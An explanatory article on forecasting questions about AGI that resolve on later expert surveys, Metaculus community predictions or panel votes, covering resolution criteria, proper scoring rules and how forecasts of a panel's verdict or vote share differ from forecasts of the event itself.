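# Forecasting questions that resolve on a later survey or community forecast about AI

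## Why some AI questions are settled by later opinion

Forecasting platforms are websites where people put probabilities on future events and later learn how well they did. The best-known questions there on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do the whole range of mental work people do, each draw well over a thousand forecasters. A question like "When will AGI be announced?" can't be settled until somebody announces it, which may take decades or never happen. Forecasters can instead predict what the median forecast for that date will be a year from now on Metaculus, one of these platforms. Anyone can settle that question in twelve months by looking up the number on the site, whatever AI has or hasn't done by then.

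Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020 and has a closing date of 1 January 2200. The median date for this weak AGI question moved from 23 June 2028 in June 2026 to 3 September 2027 in October 2026. Metaculus also has a general AI question with stricter tests, and its median in October was 8 November 2030. Anyone who had predicted in June that the weak AGI median would be earlier by October would already have been proved right, while forecasts of the date itself still cannot be scored.

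### What a forecasting platform does

Every question has resolution criteria, the written rules for which later fact decides the answer and how. Metaculus likens them to a legal contract, and they override the background text wherever the two conflict. The answer may be yes or no, a number, or a date. For numbers and dates, forecasters spread probability over a range, such as 10% before 2028 and 30% between 2028 and 2032. Forecasters can revise any forecast until the question closes. Meanwhile, Metaculus publishes the community prediction, a running median of current forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. At the end, someone resolves the question by declaring the answer, and the platform calculates the scores.

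The scoring has to reward honesty. A scoring rule is called "proper" if forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened is not proper. Someone asked whether a fair die will land on six should say 17%, which would average 0.72 under this rule, but saying 5% would average 0.80. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives this example and then introduces the log score, ln(p), which is the natural logarithm of the probability p that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Under the log score, saying 17% averages −0.45, which is better than the −0.54 for saying 5% or the −0.51 for saying 30%.

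Metaculus rescales the log score to make it readable. Its Baseline score for a yes/no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer, so a forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the correct answer scores 100. A forecaster who believes 80% and says 80% gets +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No, for an expected score of 0.8 × 68 − 0.2 × 132 = 28. Saying 90% instead lowers the expected score to 21. Metaculus also gives a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It averages both scores over time, so a good forecast counts for more the longer it stands.

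Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and as Annulled, a label introduced in April 2023, when the facts are clear but the question was flawed, for instance because it rested on an assumption that failed. Either way, the question closes without a yes, a no or a number, and nobody gets a score. One AI question that resolved Ambiguous was *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, about a contest in which judges try to tell chatbots from people. The median forecast among its five forecasters was July 2031.

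### Who decides: Metaculus and Manifold

Only Metaculus administrators resolve public questions on the platform. An older copy of its question-writing guide rules out letting question authors or other community members do so. Metaculus can make an exception for a question it thinks could rank in the top 1% by impact, assigning it to a Resolution Council, a person or group whose judgment settles the question. Forecasters compete for scores and leaderboard places, and for cash prizes in tournaments, but they don't place bets.

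Manifold is a market that runs on mana, a play currency that users cannot convert into cash. New users start with 1,000 mana and buy shares in an answer. A Yes share pays 1 mana if the market resolves Yes and nothing if it resolves No, so a price of 0.75 mana implies a probability of 75%. Anyone can open a market. Under the rules as of April 2026, the person who opened it also resolves it and may use their own judgment. The founders, James, Stephen and Austin, presented that freedom as one of the main differences between Manifold and its older rivals.

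Manifold's moderators overturn a creator's resolution in exceptional cases. Manifold advises them to correct a decision that everyone agrees is wrong but to let a defensible one stand. They can also cancel a market by resolving it N/A, which returns traders' mana. Creators used to be able to do this too, but now only moderators and staff can.

Vague and precise questions both have drawbacks. In the comments on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a LessWrong post, one commenter agreed that the average Manifold market is far too vague, but added that many people wouldn't bother to ask questions if every one had to be as precise as Metaculus's. The same commenter said it's not uncommon for a Metaculus question to resolve against the fairly clear common-sense answer because of what most people would consider a technicality.

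### Questions that resolve too late, or never

Forecasters learn how accurate they are from scores, but questions about AGI dates produce very few. In 2023 the median forecast for weak AGI was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. That month has passed and the question is still open, so neither someone who put most of their probability on the 2020s nor someone who put it on the 2060s has received a score.

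Even an answer may not pay much. Metaculus averages scores over a question's whole scheduled life and counts zeros for whatever time remains after an early resolution. If weak AGI arrived at the current median, the question would have run for about 7.6 of its 180 years, and a forecaster who had been right since the first day would keep about 4% of the score. (Whether Metaculus will really apply its rule that strictly to a question with a closing date in 2200 is another matter.)

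The record of resolved AI questions can be thin. Of the 41 AI date questions in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the community had given 11 at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of the post, and four had. The post concludes that the community was slightly overconfident, but only tentatively, partly because one of the open questions arguably should have resolved already. Other questions have timelines that begin only when AGI arrives. Metaculus' *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known* has 60 forecasters, some of whom can't expect to see the result.

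Delay also distorts market prices. A trader who pays 95 mana for shares that return 100 in ten years earns about half a percent a year, which is a poor use of mana even if the shares are certain to pay. So an unlikely outcome can stay priced at 5% when nobody thinks it is that likely. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, the blogger Zvi reserves the right to resolve his own long markets early when he thinks the remaining uncertainty mostly reflects interest rates. To counter the problem, Manifold lends traders mana against their open positions. According to an earlier version of the Manifold FAQ, these loans make it worthwhile to bet on markets that take months or years.

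If somebody does announce AGI, people may still disagree about whether it counts. In October 2026 the community prediction on Metaculus's weak AGI question put a quarter of its probability before 23 September 2026, a date already past. Some of that may come from forecasters who never updated their predictions, and some from people who think a qualifying system already exists but Metaculus has yet to recognise it. People may also doubt that a system that meets Metaculus's criteria is AGI. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, only a handful of traders took part, and they put 76% on Yes. The market's creator will decide it by whether they feel comfortable applying the word AGI to the system that settles the general AI question.

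Careful drafting reduces ambiguity in a question's resolution criteria but doesn't remove it. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example from outside AI. A market asked whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power, and its criteria depended on whether something "prevented" him from fulfilling his duties. That wording left it unclear whether a brief interruption, such as half an hour stuck in an elevator, would count.

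Human extinction is the extreme case, because payouts and scores can't encourage honest forecasts of it. In January 2024, the research group AI Impacts pointed out in *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* that a market can't reward a correct prediction if the predicted outcome prevents the payout. Scores have the same problem. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has a 20% chance. If she says 20% and humanity survives, she gets a Baseline score of +68. If she says 0.1%, the lowest figure Metaculus accepts, she gets +99.9. The dishonest forecast would score −897 if humanity went extinct, but nobody would be left to apply that penalty, and a scoring rule is proper (it rewards honest forecasts) only if it is applied to every outcome.

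In October 2026, the community prediction on "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?" was 1%, from 168 forecasters. They may well believe that, but they have an incentive to give a low number whatever they believe, and no later score will show whether the forecasts were sincere. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* mentions "Will all humans die by AI" alongside markets that could only ever resolve one way.

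### Four places to look for an answer

Question writers can avoid waiting for a distant event by asking what people will say about it by an earlier date. The resolution source of such a question is the survey, community forecast, person or body whose later statement decides it.

The opinion that settles a question can come from a later expert survey. For instance, a question might ask for the median year for human-level AI in the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts runs among published AI researchers. A later community prediction can also settle a question. One answer in a list of 2026 predictions on Manifold pays out if Metaculus's AGI estimate is earlier than 2030 at some point during the year. Other questions depend on a vote by a panel or by users. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to predict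 the panel's own later vote. Finally, a question can depend on a statement by a named person or body. "Will OpenAI claim GPT-5 is AGI within 30 days after its release?" drew 121 forecasters on Metaculus and resolved No.

Intersubjective resolution means deciding a question by a group's later judgment, expressed in a survey, community prediction or vote, instead of by direct measurement. A published opinion is itself a fact, so people who disagree about what AGI is can still agree on what number a survey reported. These questions can therefore meet Metaculus's advice to ask about objective facts and not matters of opinion, though the fit is a little awkward.

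### The event and the people

Settling a question this way makes the forecast depend on the people who will give the answer as well as on the underlying event, such as the arrival of AGI. A forecaster can be right about the event but wrong about how those people will answer. If a company builds a system that meets most definitions of AGI but follows its lawyers' advice not to say so, then "Will the company claim AGI?" resolves No. If its marketing department calls an ordinary chatbot AGI, the same question resolves Yes.

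A group's forecast can also change because its membership changes, even if no individual member changes their mind. Between June and October 2026, the weak AGI median moved almost ten months earlier while the number of forecasters on the question rose from about 1,700 to about 1,800, so newcomers could have caused part of the shift. Someone trying to predict the shift in June would have needed a view on the summer's AI news, who would be forecasting by the autumn, and how strongly they would react.

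Metaculus's FAQ distinguishes two kinds of question. Some are meant to track what a particular organisation or person says. Others are meant to track the truth, and use a source because it is close enough, as with an official count of COVID-19 deaths. If a source shuts down or becomes inadequate, administrators try to replace it with a functional equivalent unless the question's wording forbids that. This seems sensible for a death count, because the number of deaths doesn't depend on who counts them. But if administrators replaced one survey of AI researchers with another, different people would be answering, and forecasts about the first group would be scored on the second group's answers.

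## What the question texts say and leave open

Take a question such as "What year will AI researchers give for human-level AI in their next survey?" It seems clear enough until someone has to resolve it. More than one organisation surveys AI researchers, a survey may ask about human-level AI in more than one way, and a thousand respondents give a thousand answers, which somebody has to turn into a single year. To avoid arguments later, the person writing the question has to settle seven things in advance:

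1. Which survey, panel or community forecast decides the answer?
2. Which item in it counts, if it has several on the same subject?
3. Which statistic counts, such as the median, the mean or the share of people who said Yes?
4. Whose answers count?
5. On what date does someone read off the result?
6. What happens on an exact tie?
7. What happens if the survey or forecast never appears?

The choice of statistic can change the answer by decades. If five researchers answer 2030, 2032, 2035, 2060 and 2200, their median is 2035 and their mean is 2071. LEAP surveys experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and the public, so "the LEAP median" could be any of three numbers. Metaculus's weak AGI median shifted so much over the summer of 2026 that a question about its "2026 forecast" needs to specify a day.

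Small panels tie fairly often. If ten people each have an even chance of voting either way, they will split five against five about a quarter of the time. The Manifold market *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, which depends on a yearly user poll, handles ties by requiring more than 50% of respondents to say Yes.

The right forecast can depend on how a question resolves if the survey doesn't appear by the deadline. Suppose a question asks whether a survey's median will fall before 2040. There's a 70% chance that the survey comes out in time and, if it does, a 60% chance that its median is before 2040. A forecaster should say 42% if the question resolves No without a survey, but 60% if Metaculus would annul it. Under the first rule, the forecast depends partly on the organisers' timetable. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting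 questions, gives a similar example about the video game Dota 2. A question about how efficiently the best AI agent would learn the game could depend on whether OpenAI decided to build another agent, which has little to do with how hard the game is.

### A consensus of historians

In *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours* (Metaculus question 7252), the user uganda asked how long before the public news "historical consensus" will place the first AGI. The question's tags include the Manhattan Project, presumably because that project ran for years before the public heard of it. When the question had 60 forecasters, their median was 1,207 hours, or about 50 days. They put a quarter of their probability below 221 hours (nine days) and a quarter above 5,321 hours (a little over seven months), including 16.8% above 10,000 hours. Metaculus later showed a median of 1,334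 hours from 65 forecasters, in a list that also included Anthony's *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (2020).

The title gives the unit and roughly when to check the answer, but leaves almost everything else open. "Historical consensus" could mean the leading textbooks, a survey of historians or whatever encyclopedia people use by then, and these might disagree. If half of historians say ten days and the other half say a year, there is no consensus, and averaging the two would give a figure no historian believes. Even the start of the 50 years is debatable, because people who disagree about which system was the first AGI will disagree about when it became public.

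The title is also ambiguous about the event historians are supposed to date, which is when the system "came online". Suppose a company finishes training a system, tests it privately for 60 days, and then announces and releases it on the same day. Historians who count from the end of training would answer 1,440 hours, while those who count from the release would answer zero. That difference is larger than the median forecast.

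Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the Clairvoyance Test, which comes from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. The writer asks whether a clairvoyant could say definitively how the question resolves. A clairvoyant who had read every history of AI published in the 2080s would still have to decide how much agreement makes a consensus. Under the same guidelines, moderators should reject a question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it's important enough to justify the work. An administrator could look up a survey median in that time, but surveying a field of history would take much longer.

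The loose wording has an advantage, though, because nobody knows which journals, professional bodies or encyclopedias will exist half a century after AGI. A writer who named one today could easily pick one that disappears.

### Agreement among industry experts

Victor Li's Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* drew 268 traders. When Li opened it, the community prediction on Metaculus's weak AGI question was 18 October 2025. The market would resolve Yes if, "in retrospect by the end of 2025", someone had achieved weak AGI and industry experts agreed. At one point, traders put the probability of Yes at 29%.

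Several traders objected to the words "industry experts." Brandon Norman wanted to bet but refused to accept the resolution criteria, because he thought people in the industry would exaggerate what their own products could do. He compared it to asking car salesmen how good the car is. He wanted a scientific test instead, perhaps a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. Another trader replied that "Turing test" isn't well defined either and that ChatGPT had already passed some versions.

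Other traders asked how much Metaculus's own tests mattered. One, ahalekelly, thought that every current language model had seen maths questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, during training, and that no developer would remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. A strict reading of the criteria could therefore disqualify a very capable system. Another trader pointed out that Li had already said expert consensus would count, not the strict criteria.

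Noa Nabeshima asked how the market would resolve if nobody ran the Turing test and experts disagreed about whether a system would pass it. Li answered that it would resolve Yes if Li believed the system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed, and No otherwise. Li admitted that "majority of industry experts" was a vague measure and promised to use common sense. Nabeshima then asked about a system that experts call weak AGI even though it can't solve Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game that is one of Metaculus's tests. Li's replies don't cover that case.

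Judged by the seven questions, Li's text and replies are clear about the date, since Li committed to resolving the market on 1 January 2026, and the word "majority" covers ties. But the group of experts is unknown, and its members may never have been asked the question. Experts don't normally issue a joint year-end statement on whether weak AGI exists, so Li would have had to piece their views together from interviews and social media, where people with strong opinions are easier to find.

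Li also had a stake in the result. In the same exchange, Li wrote of expecting weak AGI to exist by the deadline but betting on No, because industry experts probably wouldn't recognise it. This separates the underlying event from what people will say about it. But Li would also judge whether experts agreed, and stood to gain mana if they didn't. Nothing suggests that Li meant to cheat, but the group of experts was so vaguely defined that it would be hard for anyone to check Li's judgement.

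Another creator avoided the problem by giving up all discretion. Manifold's *Discourse about AGI and superintelligence will become less fashionable and less common* uses a prediction by Forbes writer Rob Toews and resolves according to his own article reviewing his 2026 predictions. The creator promises to follow the article even if everyone else disagrees with it, and so might bet in the market too. Because the question depends on one man's judgment in one article, there's little to dispute if the article appears, but traders are forecasting how Toews grades himself.

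A market can also leave the meaning of consensus open but describe how the creator will look for it. In *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?*, the creator plans to ask several AI models and then check their summaries against discussions among human experts. To count as clear, a safety plan must be about as specific as the Manhattan Project's plan was a year before Hiroshima. Traders learn more from this than from Li's text. But the creator will choose the models partly by how fair they seem, and two models could reasonably disagree about who counts as an expert.

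### One person's feeling, with a poll as backup

The Manifold market on whether Metaculus's general AI question is too weak will resolve when the Metaculus question does. It resolves No if the market's creator feels comfortable calling the system that met the Metaculus criteria AGI, and Yes if that seems absurd to them.

If the creator's view falls in the wide range between "comfortable" and "absurd", the market may resolve to a percentage, and each Yes share then pays that fraction of a mana. The creator would probably get the percentage by polling "a couple of AI safety researchers I like" and averaging their answers. If one researcher says 90% and the other says 20%, a Yes share pays 0.55 mana. If the creator instead chose a second researcher who says 80%, it would pay 0.85.

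Traders get some help in guessing how the creator will react. The creator will consider whether the system has fundamental limitations that would stop it from running a company, developing medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war. A system that could do these things if given more computing power and resources would be closer to AGI than one that could never do them.

The text specifies who will judge and when, but not which researchers the creator will ask, how many, or what the questions will be. It also doesn't cover what happens if Metaculus annuls the general AI question, which would leave no winning system to ask about. The creator says they may cancel the market in uncertain cases, but creators can no longer do that. The median forecast for the general AI question is November 2030, so traders also depend on the creator still using the site then.

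### Whether anyone resolves the question

For the Effective Altruism Forum post on Metaculus's record mentioned earlier, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, collected all 259 questions in the site's AI category or on its separate AI subdomain. He analyzed how only 64 of them turned out: 7 about dates, 16 about numbers and 41 about whether some development would happen by a deadline. Many of the others weren't due yet, and he excluded some resolved questions that had little to do with the pace of AI.

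There was also a backlog of overdue questions. After Dillon published the post, the person who had written many of them told him that he intended to resolve up to 40 within a few weeks. Dillon asked again a few months later and got no reply. Eighteen months after the promise, Dillon added a note to the post saying this hadn't happened. At least on the AI subdomain, forecasters' scores seem to have depended on one volunteer or employee having time to resolve the questions.

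Even the questions that resolved did not always measure what the technology could do. Dillon found cases where performance on a task had improved less than forecasters expected, apparently because nobody had tried. In another case, a system had met the technical specifications, but the question also required a journal submission and nobody had made one. A forecaster could have been right about the technology and still scored badly. Questions about surveys and panels carry the same risk because they always depend on someone publishing the results.

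Metaculus now invites forecasters to tag its administrators about an overdue question, at most once a week per question. The 15-minute limit on new questions should also help reduce the backlog. The Annulled label probably helps less, because administrators could already close flawed questions as Ambiguous. It is unclear whether the average wait has become shorter.

### Metaculus's advice on opinions and on its own forecasts

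Metaculus has a checklist for moderators who approve questions, and several of its items count against questions about later opinion. Its examples come from around 2021, so practice may have changed. One item discourages questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words, unless the words are formal or well-defined terms. The checklist's examples of poor questions include one asking when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede. Public figures under pressure choose vague words, and forecasters then argue over whether those words count. "Will industry experts agree that this is weak AGI?" has much the same weakness, but a question that resolves on a published survey median avoids it because the median is a number.

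The checklist also rules out resolving questions by user polls in the comments. The answer should almost always come from an outside publication or from administrators' judgment.

If a question names a survey that is later cancelled, administrators might replace it with a different one, because they assume that a question is about the true answer unless the author stresses otherwise. An author who wants forecasts of one particular group's opinions can prevent this with wording from the FAQ: "This question tracks publications by [this source], regardless of publications by other sources."

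Metaculus also advises against making one question depend on another Metaculus question, because a link hides detail. This would seem to include asking where the weak AGI median will stand next year. A forecaster who hasn't read the weak AGI criteria may misunderstand what the median refers to and carry that mistake into the new question. The advice allows exceptions, and moderators can ask colleagues for a second opinion.

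That reason is unrelated to manipulation, which is possible because the same people can forecast on both questions. Someone who has predicted an earlier weak AGI median could enter an early date on the weak AGI question to pull the median earlier. One person can't move the median far among about 1,800 forecasters, but it would be easier on a question with 60. Under the submission guidelines, authors should avoid harmful self-fulfilling or self-negating effects, where a forecast changes the event itself. This rule is about harm in the world, and a slightly distorted median probably wouldn't qualify.

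Neither the guidelines nor the checklist has a rule for freezing a community prediction while another question depends on it. Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while when a question first opens, so that the first few forecasts don't influence the rest. For a new question about the weak AGI median, this would hide what other people expect the median to be. Forecasters could still see the median itself, which has been on display for years, until the new question closed.

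### A tighter version of the weak AGI market

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a bet that depended on whether restaurants "regularly sell" something, where the two sides eventually needed an arbiter to decide what the words meant. The post suggests that making ambiguity unlikely is a more realistic goal than removing it altogether. With that in mind, Li could have written the weak AGI market like this:

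> Will most of a fixed panel say that weak AGI existed by the end of 2025? On 5 January 2026, the creator will email the 21 AI researchers listed below, none of whom works for a company that sells AI models. The email will ask: "By 31 December 2025, had anyone publicly announced an AI system that you would call weak AGI?" The possible answers are Yes, No and Don't know. The creator will count the replies that arrive by 23:59 UTC on 19 January and publish them. The market resolves Yes if more than half of the people who answered Yes or No chose Yes. It resolves No if half or fewer did. If fewer than 11 people answer Yes or No, or if the creator doesn't send the email by 12 January, the creator will ask Manifold's moderators to cancel the market. The panel's answers are final, even if the creator disagrees with them. The creator will not trade in this market.

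This version has an answer to all seven questions and most of the traders' complaints. Montezuma's Revenge now matters only if the panel members think it does. Norman's car salesmen are no longer included, and the creator no longer has a bet on the result.

But the market has also become narrower. Li asked whether industry experts would agree, whereas the new version depends on how 21 people outside the industry answer one question. Even if Li had drawn the panel at random from a field in which 45% of researchers would say Yes, and everyone gave a definite answer, there would be a 32% chance of a Yes majority, so the market could easily misrepresent the field. A larger panel would reduce that risk but make the poll harder to organise. Because the names are public from the start, a trader would predict the result better by reading those 21 people's blogs than by thinking about AI progress.

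The fixed wording also has a drawback. If researchers had stopped using the term "weak AGI" by January 2026, or had started using it for something much less capable, Li's original promise to use common sense would have allowed an adjustment. The new version would have to resolve on whatever the panel answered.

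## What a forecaster should answer, worked through in numbers

Suppose a panel of AI experts will vote in 2030 on whether AI progress since 2025 was "rapid". Someone who wants a forecast about this today could ask any of three questions:

- The event question: What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- The verdict question: What is the probability that most of the panel will say it was rapid?
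- The share question: What percentage of the panel will say it was rapid?

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), titotal pointed out that a forecaster with one consistent set of beliefs can have a different correct answer to each of these three questions, even though they sound almost interchangeable. titotal numbered them 0, 1 and 2.

### From the event to the verdict

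The panel could say "rapid" because progress was rapid and the panel recognised it, or because progress was slower and the panel got it wrong. Let p be the probability of the event, a the chance that the panel says yes if the event happened, and b the chance that it says yes if the event didn't happen. The probability of a yes verdict, P, is then:

P = p·a + (1 − p)·b

In titotal's example, a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She gives the panel a 90% chance of saying "rapid" if progress was rapid and a 20% chance if it was slower. The probability that the panel says "rapid" is therefore 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154, or about 36%. In 100 such futures, the panel would say "rapid" correctly in about 21 and wrongly in about 15.

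This panel leans towards "rapid", but the two answers can differ even without a lean. If the panel has a 10% chance of error either way, a belief of 23% gives a P of about 28%, because false yeses add 7.7 points (10% of 77) and false noes remove only 2.3 (10% of 23). Equal error rates in both directions pull the answer towards 50%, so a belief of 80% becomes an answer of 74%.

The event and verdict answers can match even if the forecaster isn't certain that the panel will get it right, because the two kinds of error can cancel out. If the panel in the first example had a 3% chance of a false yes instead of 20%, P would be back at 23%. So titotal's claim that the answers match only if the forecaster is certain is slightly too strong.

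A forecaster who gives her belief about the event when the question is about the verdict will score worse on average. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. A yes verdict counts as 1 and a no as 0. The forecaster in titotal's first example would average 0.231 if she answered 36% and 0.248 if she answered 23%. Someone who said 50% without thinking about AI or the panel would average 0.250, which is barely worse than the 23% answer.

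b may be high because the forecaster has a stricter idea of AGI than the experts do, rather than because the panel makes mistakes.

### One expert and the whole panel

A forecaster may have some idea of how reliable one expert is, but a and b describe the majority. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) starts from a theorem Condorcet published in 1785. If the members of a group choose between two options, and each independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

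Suppose the panel has 57 members, each with a 60% chance of being right whatever happens. The majority would then be right about 94% of the time. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely should give these answers:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Event | her own belief | 23% |
| Verdict | 0.23 × 0.94 + 0.77 × 0.06 | 26% |
| Share | 0.23 × 0.60 + 0.77 × 0.40 | 45% |

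The share answer is nearly double the event answer, though her view of AI hasn't changed. She expects many members to be wrong but doesn't expect them to outvote the rest very often.

The verdict figure depends heavily on the members making their mistakes independently. AI experts read many of the same papers and try the same products, so they may well all be wrong together. If the 57 members shared one opinion, with a 60% chance of being right, the majority would be no more reliable than a single member and the verdict answer would also be 45%. A real panel probably falls between full independence and a single shared opinion.

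A majority can also be wrong in a predictable way. McCoy and Prelec describe a case with two possible worlds, A and B, which everyone considers equally likely at first. In world A, 80% of people see evidence that favours A, and 70% see the same evidence in world B, where it is misleading. Someone who sees it should think A is 53% likely and vote for A. She should also expect about 75% of the others to vote for A, because most people see that evidence in either world. A large panel would almost always choose A, so a and b would both be close to 100% and nobody could tell from the verdict which world they were in.

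### The share depends on the scoring rule

For the share question, the expected share is p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₀, where s₁ is the share of the panel who would say yes if the event happens and s₀ is the share who would say yes if it doesn't. The formula extends to more than two outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%. She thinks 5% of the panel would call progress rapid if it is slow, 20% if it is moderate and 80% if it is rapid. Her expected share is 1.5 + 9 + 20 = 30.5%.

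But the expected share isn't always the best answer. In titotal's panel of 57, 49 members vote "rapid" if progress is rapid. The post gives 13 as the number who vote "rapid" if it isn't, but its results follow from 11. Perhaps the 13 came from mistakenly applying the 23% probability of rapid progress to the panel of 57. With 11, the expected number of "rapid" votes is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 = 19.7, or 35% of the panel, as in the post. With 13, it would be 21.3, or 37%.

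Keeping to 11, here is how three possible answers would do on average, measured in votes:

| Answer | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 votes (19%) | 332 | 8.7 |
| 20 votes (35%) | 256 | 13.6 |
| 49 votes (86%) | 1,112 | 29.3 |

Squared error penalizes large misses heavily. If progress turns out to be rapid, an answer of 11 is 38 votes too low and receives a penalty of 1,444 points, so moving some way towards 49 reduces the expected penalty. The expected penalty is lowest at the mean of the possible results, about 20 votes.

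Absolute error gives every vote of error the same weight. If the forecaster raises her answer from 11 to 12, she does one vote worse in 77% of futures and one vote better in 23%, so she should stay at 11, the median of the possible results. She should still answer 11 if her probability of rapid progress rises to 49%, but switch to 49 votes once it passes 50%. The post gives the 11-vote answer as 20% of the panel, though 11 out of 57 is closer to 19%. It also reports that LEAP uses squared error, which makes 35% the best answer in this example.

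Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted again. They'll presumably all know, so the result will be close to 0% or 100%. Bouchard argued that someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should therefore answer 100% and someone who thinks it's 49% likely should answer 0%, and couldn't see how to recover a probability from either answer. Those answers are right if forecasts are scored by absolute error, but under squared error the two people should answer 51% and 49%, which are their probabilities. So a share question can measure belief in an event if the group will be unanimous and correct and the respondents know they should give the mean.

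Without those conditions, a forecaster can't even infer the chance of a majority from the share. Bouchard compares it with an election model that predicts 55% of the national vote for Joe Biden. His chance of winning might be 70%, 80% or 90%, but it isn't 55%. In titotal's panel, 49 votes is a majority but 11 isn't, so the forecaster should give a 23% chance of a "rapid" majority while predicting that 35% of the panel will vote for it.

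Forecasters need to know the scoring rule before they answer. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster, the "statistician", knew how the simulation generated prices and gave the true mean every day. Another, the "pessimist", always answered 0.05. The statistician had a lower average squared error than the pessimist (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher average absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). If the statistician had given the true median instead, the average absolute error would have been 0.86, lower than either forecaster's. Gneiting concludes that organisers should either announce the scoring rule in advance or ask for a particular statistic, such as the mean.

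Something similar happened in a real contest to predict changes in the number of deaths from armed conflict. Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* that most teams had tuned their models to squared error. On a different measure, which added a penalty for getting the direction of change wrong, none of them beat a model that always predicted no change.

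The choice between mean and median often matters much less than this. Bracher and colleagues give an example with a mildly lopsided range of outcomes, where reporting the mean under absolute error raises the average error from 0.192 to 0.195, an increase of less than 2%. In titotal's panel, the same mistake raises the average error from 8.7 votes to 13.6, an increase of more than 50%, because the possible results are in two clumps far apart. On Metaculus, the forecaster could avoid the problem by putting 77% of her probability around 11 votes and 23% around 49.

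### Working backwards to a belief

Readers of a survey usually care about p, the probability of the event. If they know a and b, they can rearrange the verdict formula:

p = (P − b) / (a − b)

Epidemiologists use this formula to correct for inaccurate medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. Another study estimated that this kind of test detects about 94% of infections and gives about 3% of uninfected people a false positive. The formula gives an estimated true rate of 2.4%, so over half of the positive results were probably false.

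The HIV researchers could look up a and b because someone had tried the test on people whose infection status was known from a better test. Nobody can measure a and b that way for a panel that will vote once, in 2030, on something that has never happened before. A forecast of the panel's verdict also depends on the forecaster's own guesses at a and b, which readers can't see.

The belief a reader infers depends heavily on those guesses. Suppose a forecaster answers the verdict question with 36%, and a reader assumes that a is 90%. The formula then gives a belief of about 33% if the reader thinks b is 10%, about 23% if b is 20%, and 10% if b is 30%. If b is 40%, the result is about −8%, which is impossible for a probability. Edwards and colleagues use impossible results like this to rule out combinations of a and b, but many combinations remain.

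The formula also becomes very sensitive to small changes in the answer when a and b are close together. If a respondent rounds her answer to the nearest 5%, the answer can change by up to 2.5 points. That can change the calculated belief by up to 3.6 points when a is 90% and b is 20%, and by up to 12.5 points when a is 60% and b is 40%.

When a equals b, the formula divides by zero, so we can't recover the forecaster's own belief about AI progress. titotal imagines two people who both say there's a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid". The first thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel completely. The second thinks the panel members vote at random, and would say 50% whether they were sure that AI will transform the world by 2030 or sure that it won't.

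They'd also give the same answer to the share question under squared error, since each expects half the votes on average. Their full distributions would differ, though. The first would put half of her probability near zero votes and half near 57, while the second would put about 97% between 21 and 36. Even then, nobody could tell what the second person believes about AI. The obvious solution, which titotal recommends, is to ask forecasters directly for the probability of the event, alongside questions about the panel that organisers can score later.

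### Predicting what a group believes

In the examples so far, the panel has voted after the event should have happened. Many surveys instead ask people to forecast something still in the future, such as the year AGI will arrive. The forecaster then has to predict those forecasts, and her own view of the event is useful mainly as evidence of what other people think.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) works out when a forecaster's prediction of the group's forecast should match her own belief. It proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two teams and rewarding each person more the smaller the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and reach the best available answer, each person does best by reporting what she believes.

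But there are exceptions. If she believes AGI will arrive in 2032 but expects the other team to be too cautious and say 2040, she should answer 2040. She should also ignore evidence that only she has. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams to make such evidence rare. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, there's only about a 0.5% chance that they'll all miss it. When the survey is several years away, today's private evidence may also be common knowledge by then, but the delay may not reduce bias much.

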